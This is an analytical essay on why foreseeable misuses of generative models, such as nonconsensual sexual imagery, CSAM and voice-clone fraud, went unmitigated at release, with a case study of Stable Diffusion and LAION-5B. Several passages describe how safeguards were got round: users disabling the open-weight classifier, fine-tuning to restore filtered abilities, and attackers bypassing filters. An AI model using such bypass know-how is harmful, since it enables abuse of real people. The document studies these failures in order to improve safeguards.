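# Why foreseeable misuses of generative models still went unmitigated at release

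## When is a misuse foreseeable, and what counts as guarding against it?

Generative models are AI systems that produce new images, video, audio or text from a prompt or an example. Since 2022 they have become cheap, realistic and easy to use, and some people have used them for purposes that the developers disclaim, including making sexual images of real people, committing fraud with imitated voices, and deceiving people on a large scale. Researchers and journalists warned of these uses years before capable models came out. Several models still reached the public with weak safeguards or none. A safeguard is any measure by a developer or distributor that prevents a misuse or makes it harder.

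Two kinds of abuse come up repeatedly. Nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent, now often with AI. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) also counts threats to make or share such images, since a threat alone may be enough for extortion. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of children, including AI-generated imagery where the law covers it. Nobody has good figures for how common either is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% of respondents knew of someone having generated intimate images of them without consent.

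### What the models do

A developer builds an image generator by training a neural network on a very large collection of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Most recent image generators are diffusion models. During training, the developer adds random noise to pictures, and the network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's text. Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh (2023), in *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, trace the shift to diffusion models from an older method, in which one network produced images and a second tested whether they looked authentic.

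A generative image model can combine things it learned separately, so it can draw a scene nobody has ever photographed or place a real person in a scene that never took place. If the model has not learned what the person looks like, a user can often teach it by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples, such as photographs of that person.

Text generators repeatedly predict the next fragment of text. Voice cloning generates speech in a particular person's voice from a sample recording. Both are now good enough to deceive people. In studies that Bengio and colleagues review, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time, and people who had chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five minutes mistook its text for a human's 77% of the time.

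### What the developer controls after release

A hosted model runs only on its developer's servers. The developer receives every prompt, so it can filter, log or refuse prompts, close a user's account, and fix a fault for all users at once. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's learned parameters, and anyone can download, run and alter them. Some companies take an intermediate approach and let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers, but the main distinction is whether the developer still controls the model after release.

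Open release lets researchers inspect the model, small organisations adapt it to a neglected language or a specialised task, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines. But it is irreversible. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a hosting site can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but copies survive elsewhere and no developer can oblige their owners to install a correction. Users can also remove many of the model's protections or train them away. The developer's earlier decisions about what the model would learn last best. Bengio and colleagues cite one estimate that removing harmful material before training resists later harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken some legitimate abilities.

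A developer that hosts its model can control how people use it, but won't necessarily do so. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a hosted model.

### Where a safeguard can act

There are six points at which someone can intervene:

- Training data: the developer removes a kind of content before training, so that the model learns little about it (training-data filtering).
- The trained model: the developer teaches it to refuse certain requests, or suppresses an ability that it has already acquired.
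- Prompts and outputs: a safety classifier, which is a separate program, checks what goes in and what comes out and blocks whatever it judges forbidden.
- Access and identity: the developer requires registration, or a consent check (a step that tests whether the person whose voice or face a user supplies has agreed), or chooses a staged release, giving access in steps so as to watch for misuse before widening it.
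- Monitoring: the developer looks for patterns of abuse in the logs and suspends the accounts responsible.
- Distribution: model-sharing sites, such as Hugging Face and Civitai, where people publish and download models and altered versions of them, refuse to carry those that serve abuse; app stores, search engines and payment companies can do likewise.

None of these is complete. Guidance published in 2024 by NIST, the US standards agency, describes the difficulties with sexual imagery in some detail. Every automated filter makes errors, and a stricter one discards more harmless data. LAION-5B, a very large public set of images and captions, still contained some CSAM after its makers tried to remove explicit and harmful content. Even a model trained on data with no CSAM could generate it by combining what it learned from innocent pictures of children with what it learned from sexual pictures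 of adults. Consent, on which the definition of NCII depends, is not usually visible in an image, so a classifier can recognise nudity but not whether the person agreed. This difficulty is smaller for a developer willing to block all sexual images of identifiable people than for one that wants to permit some of them.

Developers therefore combine safeguards. An early example is OpenAI's DALL-E 2, a hosted image generator released in April 2022. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI reported that it filtered sexual content out of the training data, had outsiders attack the system before launch, blocked explicit prompts and the names of celebrities, screened the finished images, required registration, and suspended suspicious users. Researchers later got some sexual content past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that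 anyone had used DALL-E 2 at scale to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of particular people.

### Absent, nominal and imperfect safeguards

A useful way to compare safeguards is to ask what each one makes a person intent on misuse do differently. DALL-E 2's safeguards were very different from those of a model whose only protection was a licence forbidding abuse, and saying that both "failed" obscures that difference.

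A safeguard against misuse can be absent, nominal or imperfect. A nominal safeguard, such as unenforceable terms of use or a box to tick declaring that one has permission to copy a voice, takes almost no effort to get round. Getting round an imperfect safeguard takes time, skill or money, or risks detection, but some people still manage it. Nearly every safeguard that works at all is imperfect. The second 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) reports tests in which sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past AI safeguards about half the time. Most people who might misuse an image generator are not sophisticated attackers, and a safeguard that an expert can get past may still stop them.

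The same safeguard can be imperfect in one setting and nominal in another. A safety classifier is a real obstacle when it runs on the developer's own server, but when it ships with downloadable weights, users can disable it because they control the computer it runs on. Kamachee and colleagues make the same criticism of the classifier released with Stable Diffusion, the open-weight image generator of August 2022, and of the model's licence.

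Nominal protection seems to be common. Kamachee and colleagues examined what the developers of ten popular open-weight video generators had disclosed about NCII. The most common measure, disclosed by five developers, was a licence that prohibited it. Two mentioned filtering sexual content from the training data, one in a single sentence and the other only in reply to an email. None reported a staged release or, after training, suppressing the model's ability to produce such content. Developers may have taken measures they did not disclose, and some may have published more in languages other than English. Even when a developer reports filtering, outsiders may be unable to judge how serious the effort was. Alibaba says it filtered the training data for Wan, which people use heavily for sexual content, but gives too little detail to tell.

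### Three tests of foreseeability

A foreseeable misuse is a harmful use, contrary to the developer's stated purpose, that a reasonable developer could have expected at release. Almost any misuse looks foreseeable in hindsight, so this section uses three tests based on what was known at release.

1. A public warning of the misuse existed before the release.
2. The warning named the kind of victim and the method.
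3. A usable safeguard was known.

The first test concerns public warnings because outsiders can find and date them. The lead time is the interval between a public warning and the release of a model that made the misuse easy. What a company's staff privately expected would be better evidence of its state of mind, but this rarely becomes public, and a standard based on private knowledge would favour companies that avoided investigating. An essay in The ALI Adviser, which deals with American law, makes a related criticism of liability in general, that the fear of being sued can discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks.

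A warning can meet the first test by predicting a harm that hasn't happened yet, because a developer who waits for measurements of the harm will always have to release the model first. Bird and colleagues separate "anticipated" risks of image generators, which researchers had predicted, from "observed" ones, which someone had studied empirically. Their table lists sexual images under both headings and fraud only as anticipated.

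The second test excludes warnings that could apply to any technology. A developer cannot design safeguards from the warning that "AI could be used to deceive people." A warning that people will use ordinary photographs to make sexual images of women they know is specific enough, because it identifies the user, the victim and the product feature that needs attention. The test has to be applied to each misuse separately, since a clear warning about fraud is not a warning about non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

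In the third condition, "usable" means that someone had already described or run the safeguard, that the developer could afford it, and that the product would still function normally with it. Staged release counts as a safeguard, but withholding the model permanently does not, because otherwise every release would meet the condition automatically. This condition is the most disputable of the three, since whether a safeguard is usable depends partly on what the developer is willing to give up. It is hard to argue that no safeguard was known for image generators after April 2022. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes removing CSAM from training data as established trust and safety policy, but finds that developers still do not do it universally.

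### The legal idea

The European Union's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. This is broader than the three tests because it requires only that people could be expected to behave in that way, even if nobody had warned of the misuse and no remedy was known. Under the duties that the Act builds on this definition, providers must anticipate such misuse and apply measures that reflect the state of the art, as Teichmann explains in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*. The weight of those duties depends on the category of system. For generators of synthetic media, the Act as passed in 2024 chiefly required that output be marked as artificial, according to the commentary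 *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*.

Under the Act, the provider's own instructions, advertising and technical documents determine the "intended purpose". A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses from their acceptable-use policies to reduce their exposure to regulation. Such a clause may therefore benefit the company even if it prevents no misuse. Forbidding a use puts it outside the intended purpose, but that should not settle the question of misuse, because it may still be foreseeable that people will use the model that way.

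American negligence law considers foreseeability at several stages. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) traces it through duty (whether the defendant owed care to this kind of person), breach (whether the defendant took reasonable care) and proximate cause (whether the harm is closely enough connected to the conduct). Abungu worries that the requirement makes it hard for victims to win when autonomous AI agents injure people in ways nobody expected. With NCII and voice fraud, the harm was widely expected, but another person chose to commit it. Some courts decline to hold a defendant liable for enabling someone else's wrong even when it was foreseeable, though states differ on this, as they do in gun cases. A developer can therefore avoid liability for a misuse that was foreseeable at all three stages.

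Product liability comes closer to the third test. *How Should AI Liability Work* describes how the 1998 Third Restatement of Torts, an influential guide for American judges, moved claims about defective design towards weighing risk against utility, much as negligence does. A claimant generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design, in practice a safeguard the maker could have used, would have reduced the foreseeable risk.

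Canada's privacy regulator reasoned similarly about Grok. In *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA*, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that the companies could have offered image editing by less invasive means, at comparable cost and with comparable benefits, by building in robust safeguards before launch. It rejected their argument that responsibility lay primarily with users. Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, concludes that companies should be ready to show that safeguards work in practice, "rather than merely existing on paper".

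If a misuse meets all three tests, the developer could have read the warning, recognised the likely victims and copied a safeguard already in use elsewhere. It therefore can't claim that nobody knew or that nothing could be done. It can still argue that the marginal risk is small, meaning that its release adds little harm beyond what existing tools already make possible, but Bengio and colleagues caution that small additions accumulate from one release to the next.

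## What was predicted, by whom and how early?

The first warnings were about synthetic voices. In November 2016, Adobe demonstrated VoCo, experimental software for editing recorded speech as if it were text. Its developer, Zeyu Jin, took a recording of a man saying he had kissed his dogs and his wife, edited the transcript, and within seconds had him saying he had kissed someone called Jordan three times. VoCo needed about twenty minutes of a person's speech to do this.

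Critics responded within days. Eddy Borges Rey, a media lecturer at the University of Stirling, told the BBC that Adobe's programmers had ignored the ethical dilemmas and that lawyers and journalists would find it harder to rely on recordings, according to *Adobe Voco 'Photoshop-for-voice' arouses controversy*, a story carried by Amwal Al Ghad. Steven Murdoch, a security researcher at University College London, considered the narrower risk that VoCo could fool the voice checks banks had begun using to identify telephone customers. The makers of these checks said it would not, but Murdoch thought only testing could settle the question. Adobe proposed adding an inaudible watermark to edited sound, but The Register's *What's that, Adobe?* (2016) pointed out that a court might then start to discount genuine recordings because they had no watermark.

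Jin had also thought about misuse. In ITBusiness.ca's *Future Adobe products could let you put words into someone's mouth*, he hopes people will restrain themselves and accepts that, if they don't, the developers will have to protect the feature and detect its use. Adobe had set no release date and said VoCo might never become a product.

According to The Next Web (2017), the Montreal start-up Lyrebird announced a system in April 2017 that could copy a voice from only one minute of speech, and was close to selling access to developers. In an ethics statement on its website, quoted by the security company Sophos, Lyrebird acknowledged that the technology could be used to mislead diplomats, commit fraud, or cause any other harm that could follow from stealing someone's identity. It proposed releasing the technology to everyone so that the public would learn not to trust recordings.

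This may be the clearest early case of a developer foreseeing a misuse and treating it as a reason to release. The argument has some force when a judge or an editor has time to examine a recording, but much less when someone answers the phone and hears what seems to be a relative in trouble. It also leaves prevention entirely to the people being deceived. In Scientific American's article *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice*, Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, said there was no way to prevent people from using the technology to make fraudulent audio. In the same article, Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, noted a faint buzz in Lyrebird's output and thought that convincing real-time copies were still a few years away.

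### Sexual images of real women

On 11 December 2017, the technology site Motherboard published Samantha Cole's *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked*. Cole reported that a Reddit user had used machine learning to put a famous actress's face onto a performer in a pornographic video. The user's pseudonym, deepfakes, became the name for such videos. The abuse had already begun, and Cole warned that it would soon be trivially easy to make believable videos of people doing things they had never done, including having sex.

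The fullest early analysis came from two American law professors. Chesney and Citron (2018) posted the first draft of *Deep Fakes* in July 2018 and revised it until December 2019, so some passages may have been written after July 2018. They expected most victims of fake sex videos to be female, as with cyberstalking and the sharing of real intimate images. They thought the danger extended beyond celebrities, and mention one man who had made a fake video of a woman he knew from high school, using her social media photos, and another who wanted one of his former girlfriend.

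*Deep Fakes* also covers extortion, in which the blackmailer no longer needs a real secret, and false kidnapping claims backed by audio or video of the supposed hostage. It considers mostly legal remedies, such as civil and criminal liability and regulation, along with technical ways of proving that a recording is authentic. Chesney and Citron thought that none of these would be enough, and addressed their warnings to the public, policymakers and educators. They expected little from restraint by developers. They argued that access to a technology is easiest to control when it requires something scarce and tangible, such as enriched uranium. Deepfakes required only knowledge, which academics and companies had reasons to publish, so they thought the ability to make them would spread despite any efforts to safeguard it.

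That prediction was largely right, but safeguards could still have been useful. A determined programmer could already make a face-swapped video in 2018. How many other people could do so depended on how easy the next tools were to use, which the developers of those tools partly controlled.

### A warning with developers in the room

In February 2018, Brundage, Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the deliberate misuses that seemed possible within about five years. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford a year earlier. Three of its twenty-six authors worked at OpenAI, and staff from DeepMind, Google and Microsoft attended the workshop, so some leading developers had the warning at first hand. ElevenLabs and xAI, whose products are discussed later, did not yet exist, though their founders could have read the report.

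Brundage and colleagues argued that because few people can mimic another person's voice realistically, a machine that can do it makes new attacks possible. They saw no obvious reason why synthetic speech should not become indistinguishable from a real recording, unless someone built special means of authentication. They connected this with spear phishing, a fraud in which the attacker researches a particular victim and often poses as a friend or colleague. Spear phishing works better than sending everyone the same message, but it takes skilled labour. If AI does some of that labour, more criminals can attempt it, and they can profitably attack people who were not previously worth the effort.

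In the report, Brundage and colleagues also questioned AI researchers' custom of publishing nearly everything. They described openness as a scale, running from a vague account of a result to source code, trained models and tutorials. The more a developer publishes, the less skill anyone else needs to reproduce the ability. Their example of an ability that might be too risky to publish in full was voice synthesis for a given target speaker, citing Lyrebird's planned service.

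Brundage and colleagues described one alternative, "central access licensing", in effect a hosted model whose provider limits the speed of use and forbids abuse in its terms. They suggested researching this approach but did not recommend it. They did not know how well a provider could recognise malicious use, and some workshop participants thought that concentrating AI in a few organisations was the greater danger. Brundage and colleagues also warned companies against using the risk of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy.

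Brundage and colleagues wrote far less about sexual images, which received one paragraph in a discussion of political security about six pages long. They referred to "adult videos" and noted that the makers clearly labelled them as fictitious. They treated the realism of the videos as an early sign that people would stop believing what they saw, and did not mention the women whose faces appeared in them. In their defence, deepfakes emerged only while they were finishing the report. They noted that websites had begun to remove the videos, which they thought had probably slowed the technique's spread, at least among less sophisticated users.

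### Forged politicians and abused women

In June and July 2019, Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection tools, searched for deepfake videos. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) reported 14,678 videos, nearly twice the 7,964 the company had found the previous December. Pornography sites hosted 96% of the 2019 videos, with 13,254 on sites devoted to deepfakes and 802 on mainstream sites. On the five largest deepfake pornography sites, every person whose face had been inserted was a woman.

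The count has weaknesses as a warning. Ajder and colleagues looked for videos that their makers openly presented as deepfakes, so they would have missed political forgeries passed off as genuine and sexual images shared privately among classmates. They identified the subjects by looking up names in Wikidata, a database that mostly covers well-known people. This may partly explain why 99% of the women appeared to work in entertainment. The 96% figure describes what was openly available online, and the number of affected women who were not public figures remained unknown.

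Even so, public discussion did not reflect the finding. Ajder and colleagues observed that much of the media attention had gone to cyberattacks and threats to democracy. Henry Ajder told Tech Times (2019) that a debate about politics and fraud was overlooking a harm that many women already faced. Cox, writing for Vice, and SouthGATV, in *The number of deepfake videos online is spiking. Most are porn*, drew the same contrast. These are impressions rather than counts of articles, but individual stories support them. Engadget's *Fake porn is the new fake news, and the internet isn't ready* (2018) treated face-swapped videos as a new "fake news threat". DW's *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise* (2019) opened its account of the Deeptrace figures with political crises and turned to pornography in the second paragraph.

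Specialists also gave much of their attention to political forgeries. Deeptrace's report has three pages on pornography and six on politics and cybersecurity. Its two main political cases were a New Year's address by the president of Gabon, which some people suspected was fake in the lead-up to an attempted coup, and a sex tape said to show a Malaysian minister. Forensic analysts found no sign of manipulation in either. Chesney and Citron wrote at length about sexual abuse, but ten of the eleven imagined forgeries in their list of harms to society involve officials, candidates, soldiers or police.

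There was reason to worry about political deepfakes, since one forgery on the eve of an election might do more damage than thousands of videos that nobody believes. In Gabon, the mere suspicion of a deepfake seems to have added to the unrest. Counting videos is not enough to weigh these harms. California legislated against both pornographic and political deepfakes in October 2019, with one law letting people sue the makers of pornographic deepfakes of them and another against deepfakes of candidates in the sixty days before an election (Tech Brew, 2019).

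The imbalance mattered more for the remedies that people proposed. Watermarks, detectors, authentication and a sceptical public all help against deception, but they do little for a woman whose colleagues are passing round a sexual image of her, because it humiliates her even when everyone knows it is fake. Chesney and Citron understood this and described psychological damage that did not depend on anyone being fooled. Safeguards that prevent the image from being made or shared do help, and the developer is best placed to prevent it from being made. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said in a comment for the Deeptrace report that he expected deepfakes to become better, cheaper and easier to make, and he recommended that governments invest in measuring the technology.

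The same report described an app, released in June 2019, that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude in thirty seconds. Its makers withdrew it within days, after Cole had written about it, but other people repackaged the software and kept distributing it. Ajder and colleagues concluded that the makers lost control of it as soon as anyone could download it. Three years before Stable Diffusion, developers of image models could read that this demand existed and that a downloadable tool could not be recalled.

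### The lead times

In April 2022 OpenAI reported that it filtered out sexual content and blocked celebrities' names in DALL-E 2. These measures show that it expected people to ask for sexual pictures of celebrities, so its report was both a warning and a demonstration of remedies.

The table compares the warnings with later releases. Which release made each misuse easy is a matter of judgement. For sexual images, the table uses Stable Diffusion. For edited photographs, it uses the image editor that xAI added to Grok in December 2025, which drew further warnings of its own that year. For voices, it uses the cloning service that the start-up ElevenLabs opened to the public in January 2023. For text, it uses the full version of GPT-2, which OpenAI first held back and then released in November 2019.

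| Misuse | Warning | Release | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | Cole, December 2017 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 4.7 |
| Sexual images of real people | Chesney and Citron, July 2018 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 4.1 |
| Sexual images of real people | Ajder and colleagues, September 2019 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 2.9 |
| Sexual images of real people | OpenAI's precautions for DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 0.3 |
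| Undressing women in photographs | Ajder and colleagues, September 2019 | Grok's image editor, December 2025 | 6.3 |
| Imitating voices to deceive | Reactions to VoCo, November 2016 | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | 6.2 |
| Imitating voices to defraud | Lyrebird's ethics statement, April 2017 | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | 5.8 |
| Imitating voices to defraud | Brundage and colleagues, February 2018 | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | 4.9 |
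| Mass-produced deceptive text | Brundage and colleagues, February 2018 | Full GPT-2, November 2019 | 1.8 |

The first row spans December 2017 to August 2022, which is four years and eight months, or about 4.7 years.

Cole's lead time falls to a year and a half if the undressing app of June 2019 counts as the release that made the abuse easy. But that app's makers built it for the abuse, and the question here is what the developers of general image generators, who disclaim that use, should have foreseen. The app strengthens the case that they should have expected people to use a more capable generator in the same way. It also lets them argue that their release added less risk, since some of the harm would have happened without them.

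The GPT-2 row is the weakest. Brundage and colleagues foresaw automated propaganda and personalised messages to voters, but it is doubtful that GPT-2 was good enough to make either easy. The lead time would be longer if the row used a later, better text generator.

### Which warnings were specific?

Every warning in the table passes the first test because it was public before the release. The warnings differ more on the second test, which requires a warning to specify the kind of victim and the method.

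Borges Rey correctly complained that VoCo would make recordings less trustworthy, but an engineer could not have learned from this whom to protect. Murdoch's point about banks was specific enough for one kind of fraud, because it identified the customer and the voice check that an attacker would try to defeat. Lyrebird's statement identified the method but only partly the victims, as "fraud" could mean almost anything. Brundage and colleagues were more specific, describing an attacker who poses as someone the victim knows, and the kidnapping example in *Deep Fakes* was more specific still. By 2019 an insurer had also reported that the chief executive of a British energy company sent $243,000 to criminals after a call in what sounded like the voice of his superior in Germany, although Ajder and colleagues noted that nobody had produced evidence that the voice was synthetic.

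On sexual images, *Deep Fakes*, Cole's report and the Deeptrace study all identify the victims as women and the source material as ordinary pictures of them. Stable Diffusion made still images from text rather than swapping faces in video, but this is a small difference from what the warnings described. Chesney and Citron used "deep fake" for realistic falsification of images, video and audio, and in every case the abuser combines a real person's likeness with sexual material. The warnings don't cover every related harm. Deeptrace's study doesn't discuss children, so it can't count as a warning about CSAM. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is specific about impersonation but fails the test for NCII.

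The third test is whether a usable safeguard was known, and the result differs between voices and images. For voices, Brundage and colleagues had described hosted access with limits on use nearly five years before ElevenLabs opened its service. Consent rules also existed. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Forging Voices and Faces*, Lyrebird and another start-up, Voicery, had released software for synthesising one's own voice, or someone else's with permission. That requirement was only a nominal safeguard if the companies did not check for permission.

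For images, most early remedies were for courts, websites and viewers to apply. Developers could in principle have kept image models hosted, as they could with voice models, but DALL-E 2 was the first prominent image generator to show a whole set of safeguards working together in a popular kind of product. By then the harm had been public for more than four years. Stable Diffusion followed four months later, which was long enough to copy some of OpenAI's measures, such as keeping the model hosted and screening prompts. Filtering the training data was harder to do in that time, because a developer who has already trained a model on sexual images has to retrain it to benefit.

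## Why did Stable Diffusion launch with a filter that users could switch off?

OpenAI could enforce most of DALL-E 2's safeguards because the model ran only on its servers. At first, users had to give an email address, explain what they wanted the model for, and wait for access. In a critique of the new image generators written later in 2022, MIT researchers Casper, Christoffersen and Yew counted ten safeguards, although OpenAI had dropped the waiting period by late September. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*, the company also filtered the pictures users uploaded, limited how many images they could make at a time, and had people review questionable results.

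OpenAI filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the hundreds of millions of captioned images used to train DALL-E 2. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that without the filter, the model would have learned to make explicit pictures on request and might sometimes have made them in response to innocent prompts. The filtering could also amplify biases in the data, which OpenAI tried to correct by giving some of the remaining images more weight. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* later explained that the broad filters had removed a disproportionate number of images of women. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI relaxed them and relied more on narrow filters for graphic sexual content.

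Casper and colleagues thought DALL-E 2's safeguards had worked well, but they still held OpenAI partly responsible for what came next. Their reasons were that OpenAI had shown such a model was possible, published many details of its approach, and barely mentioned imitators in its report on risks. This probably overstates OpenAI's part, because researchers in Munich had published the method behind Stable Diffusion before DALL-E 2 came out.

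### An open competitor

*Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, a case study by the American child-safety charity Thorn, lists the organisations that contributed to Stable Diffusion. The CompVis research group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich and the company Runway worked on the model, and Stability AI, a London start-up, supplied the computing power. The non-profit LAION provided the training data, which Stability AI and Hugging Face had helped to fund.

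Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in stages, starting in early August 2022 with just over a thousand researchers. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that the plan for a public release was already controversial because the model lacked the filters that stopped DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures. Stability AI meant to give the weights to approved applicants on 22 August, but someone leaked them a few days earlier. In September Hugging Face let anyone use the model without signing up, through its own web page, which had a built-in filter. The staged release lasted about two weeks, and Kamachee and colleagues found no report that the early testers had looked for ways to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

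Anyone with a good consumer graphics card could run the model at home. According to the news site ActuIA, Stability AI had worked with Hugging Face's legal and ethics staff on a licence that allowed commercial use but emphasised ethical conduct. The model also came with a safety classifier. Cujobay's *Stable Diffusion AI Goes Public* (2022), a brief summary of the launch announcement, notes that the community could adjust the classifier's settings to improve it. The company therefore intended the filter to be adjustable. A writer for the website CDM thought the classifier was probably essential but expected some artists to bypass it.

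In a statement to the US Congress in May 2023, Stability AI (2023) gave its main reason for releasing models openly, which was "to promote access for all" and let developers adapt them for new uses. The company had had nine months since the launch to refine its case, but its partners had made similar arguments from the start. Christoph Schuhmann, who led LAION, told the Associated Press that he published the data partly to keep a handful of powerful companies from controlling the future of AI. Stability AI's page *Stable Safety* adds that researchers and authorities can examine an open model.

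These are reasons to publish the weights, but they don't explain why the model had to be trained on pornography. A model trained on filtered data can be just as open, as Stability AI showed three months later.

### What the safety classifier does

An image safety classifier usually begins by converting a picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. Pictures of similar things have similar embeddings. The classifier compares the embedding with those of forbidden content, or applies a rule learned from labelled examples, and produces a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software withholds the picture. A lower threshold catches more forbidden pictures but also blocks more harmless ones.

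Stable Diffusion's classifier often flagged harmless images. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) avoided the built-in classifier when measuring how often image models produce inappropriate content, because its rate of false alarms was high. False alarms also give well-meaning users a reason to turn a filter off.

A user could change the program to skip the check, as with any classifier that ships with open weights. The generator works just as well without the check because the classifier plays no part in making the picture.

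The classifier still spared ordinary users explicit pictures they had not asked for, and a company offering Stable Diffusion on its website could run the classifier on its own servers.

A developer can also use the same kind of classifier earlier, to score the training pictures and discard those with high scores. The user then has no filter to switch off. Someone who wants the missing ability has to add it by fine-tuning, which takes suitable pictures, some computing power, and either skill or help from someone who has it.

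People in the field already knew that users could undo a filter on a model's training data. OpenAI had removed pictures of people from the training data for GLIDE, an earlier image generator, and could not get the finished model to draw any. Beaumont (2022), in *LAION-5B*, reports that a programmer, Clay Mullis, restored GLIDE's ability to depict humans by fine-tuning it on part of LAION's collection. That was in March 2022, before either DALL-E 2 or Stable Diffusion came out. Stability AI could reasonably have expected some users to undo a filter on its training data, and to find this harder than removing a classifier.

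### The scores that came with LAION-5B

LAION-5B, published on 31 March 2022, is a list of 5.85 billion links to web images, with their captions. LAION began with more than 50 billion candidates and discarded about 90% of them, mainly because the caption did not match the picture well enough. It also tried to filter out illegal material. Beaumont still called the collection "uncurated", warned that it contained disturbing content, and recommended it for research, not finished commercial products.

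LAION also gave each image a score estimating the probability that it was sexual or otherwise unsafe. The classifier that produced these scores was right 96% of the time in a test on 3,000 hand-labelled images. It marked 2.9% of the 2.3 billion pairs with English captions as unsafe, or about 67 million. If a filter based on these scores missed one unsafe image in 25, for example, more than two million would remain among the English pairs alone.

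According to ActuIA, Stability AI trained the model in June 2022 on a subset of LAION-5B that another program had selected for the "beauty" of the images, based on ratings by early testers. Kamachee and colleagues point out that the training data for the 1.x versions still contained a substantial amount of sexual material.

These dates help show whether a usable safeguard was known, which is the third test of foreseeability. A developer that had to retrain its model would have had little time to follow OpenAI's April example. But the scores for LAION-5B were available about two months before the June training, and Stability AI had helped pay for the collection. Filtering with them would have removed roughly 3% of the pictures, including some useful ones, and the model might have drawn human bodies less well. Even so, the safeguard was available and required little sacrifice, and the company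 used it for its next version.

O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, report that Google built its Imagen model partly on a similar LAION dataset, but decided in 2022 not to release it after an audit found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in the data. Google was a large company with other products to sell, so withholding Imagen hurt it less than it would have hurt a start-up. Still, the audit shows that a developer could find the problem by checking its training data.

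### Child abuse images in the data

In December 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained links to CSAM. He relied mainly on hashes, short codes used to identify images. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, while a perceptual hash still matches after someone has resized or slightly altered the picture. Thiel also searched for images with embeddings close to those of known abuse images. The researchers did not look at the abuse images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could.

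The study found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew the collection at once. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* found that LAION's leaders had discussed in public chats, as early as 2021, the possibility that it contained such images. Thiel's report suggests that LAION's filters might have worked better if its leaders had consulted child-safety experts sooner.

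Nobody knows how much these images changed what Stable Diffusion could do. They were a tiny fraction of the data, and a model can produce CSAM without having learned from any. Thiel thought the images probably still had some influence. He was also concerned that repeated copies of an image could reinforce a particular victim's likeness, which would harm that person again.

In August 2024, LAION published a cleaned version of its dataset, having compared its links with more than 16 million hashes from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 matches (LAION, 2024). It regards this as an upper limit on the known material because many of the links were probably dead, but the hash lists do not cover images that nobody has reported. LAION complained that it had learned of Stanford's findings from a journalist only a day before publication, and that earlier notice would have let it act sooner.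 It also concluded that automated filters alone could not reliably keep CSAM out of a collection of this size.

According to LAION, nearly all the matches scored above 0.95 on its own scale for unsafe images, and most scored above 0.99. A developer who had used these scores in 2022 to remove sexual images from Stable Diffusion's training data would therefore have removed most of the known CSAM too, without knowing it was there. The stricter of LAION's two cleaned versions sets the threshold at 0.45 and loses only 3% of the original collection.

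It is not entirely clear who is responsible for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the most abused version. Runway published it in October 2022, and Stability AI says that it did not release it. Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* records a takedown request posted soon afterwards on the model's page, where commenters disputed who owned the model. Thorn found that altered versions of 1.5 remained the most popular way to make AI-generated CSAM in the offender communities it studied, although photorealistic AI images were only around 1% of the abuse files shared there. The original page disappeared from Hugging Face in 2024, probably because Runway removed it, but by then people had been copying the model for almost two years.

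### The filtered version and the backlash

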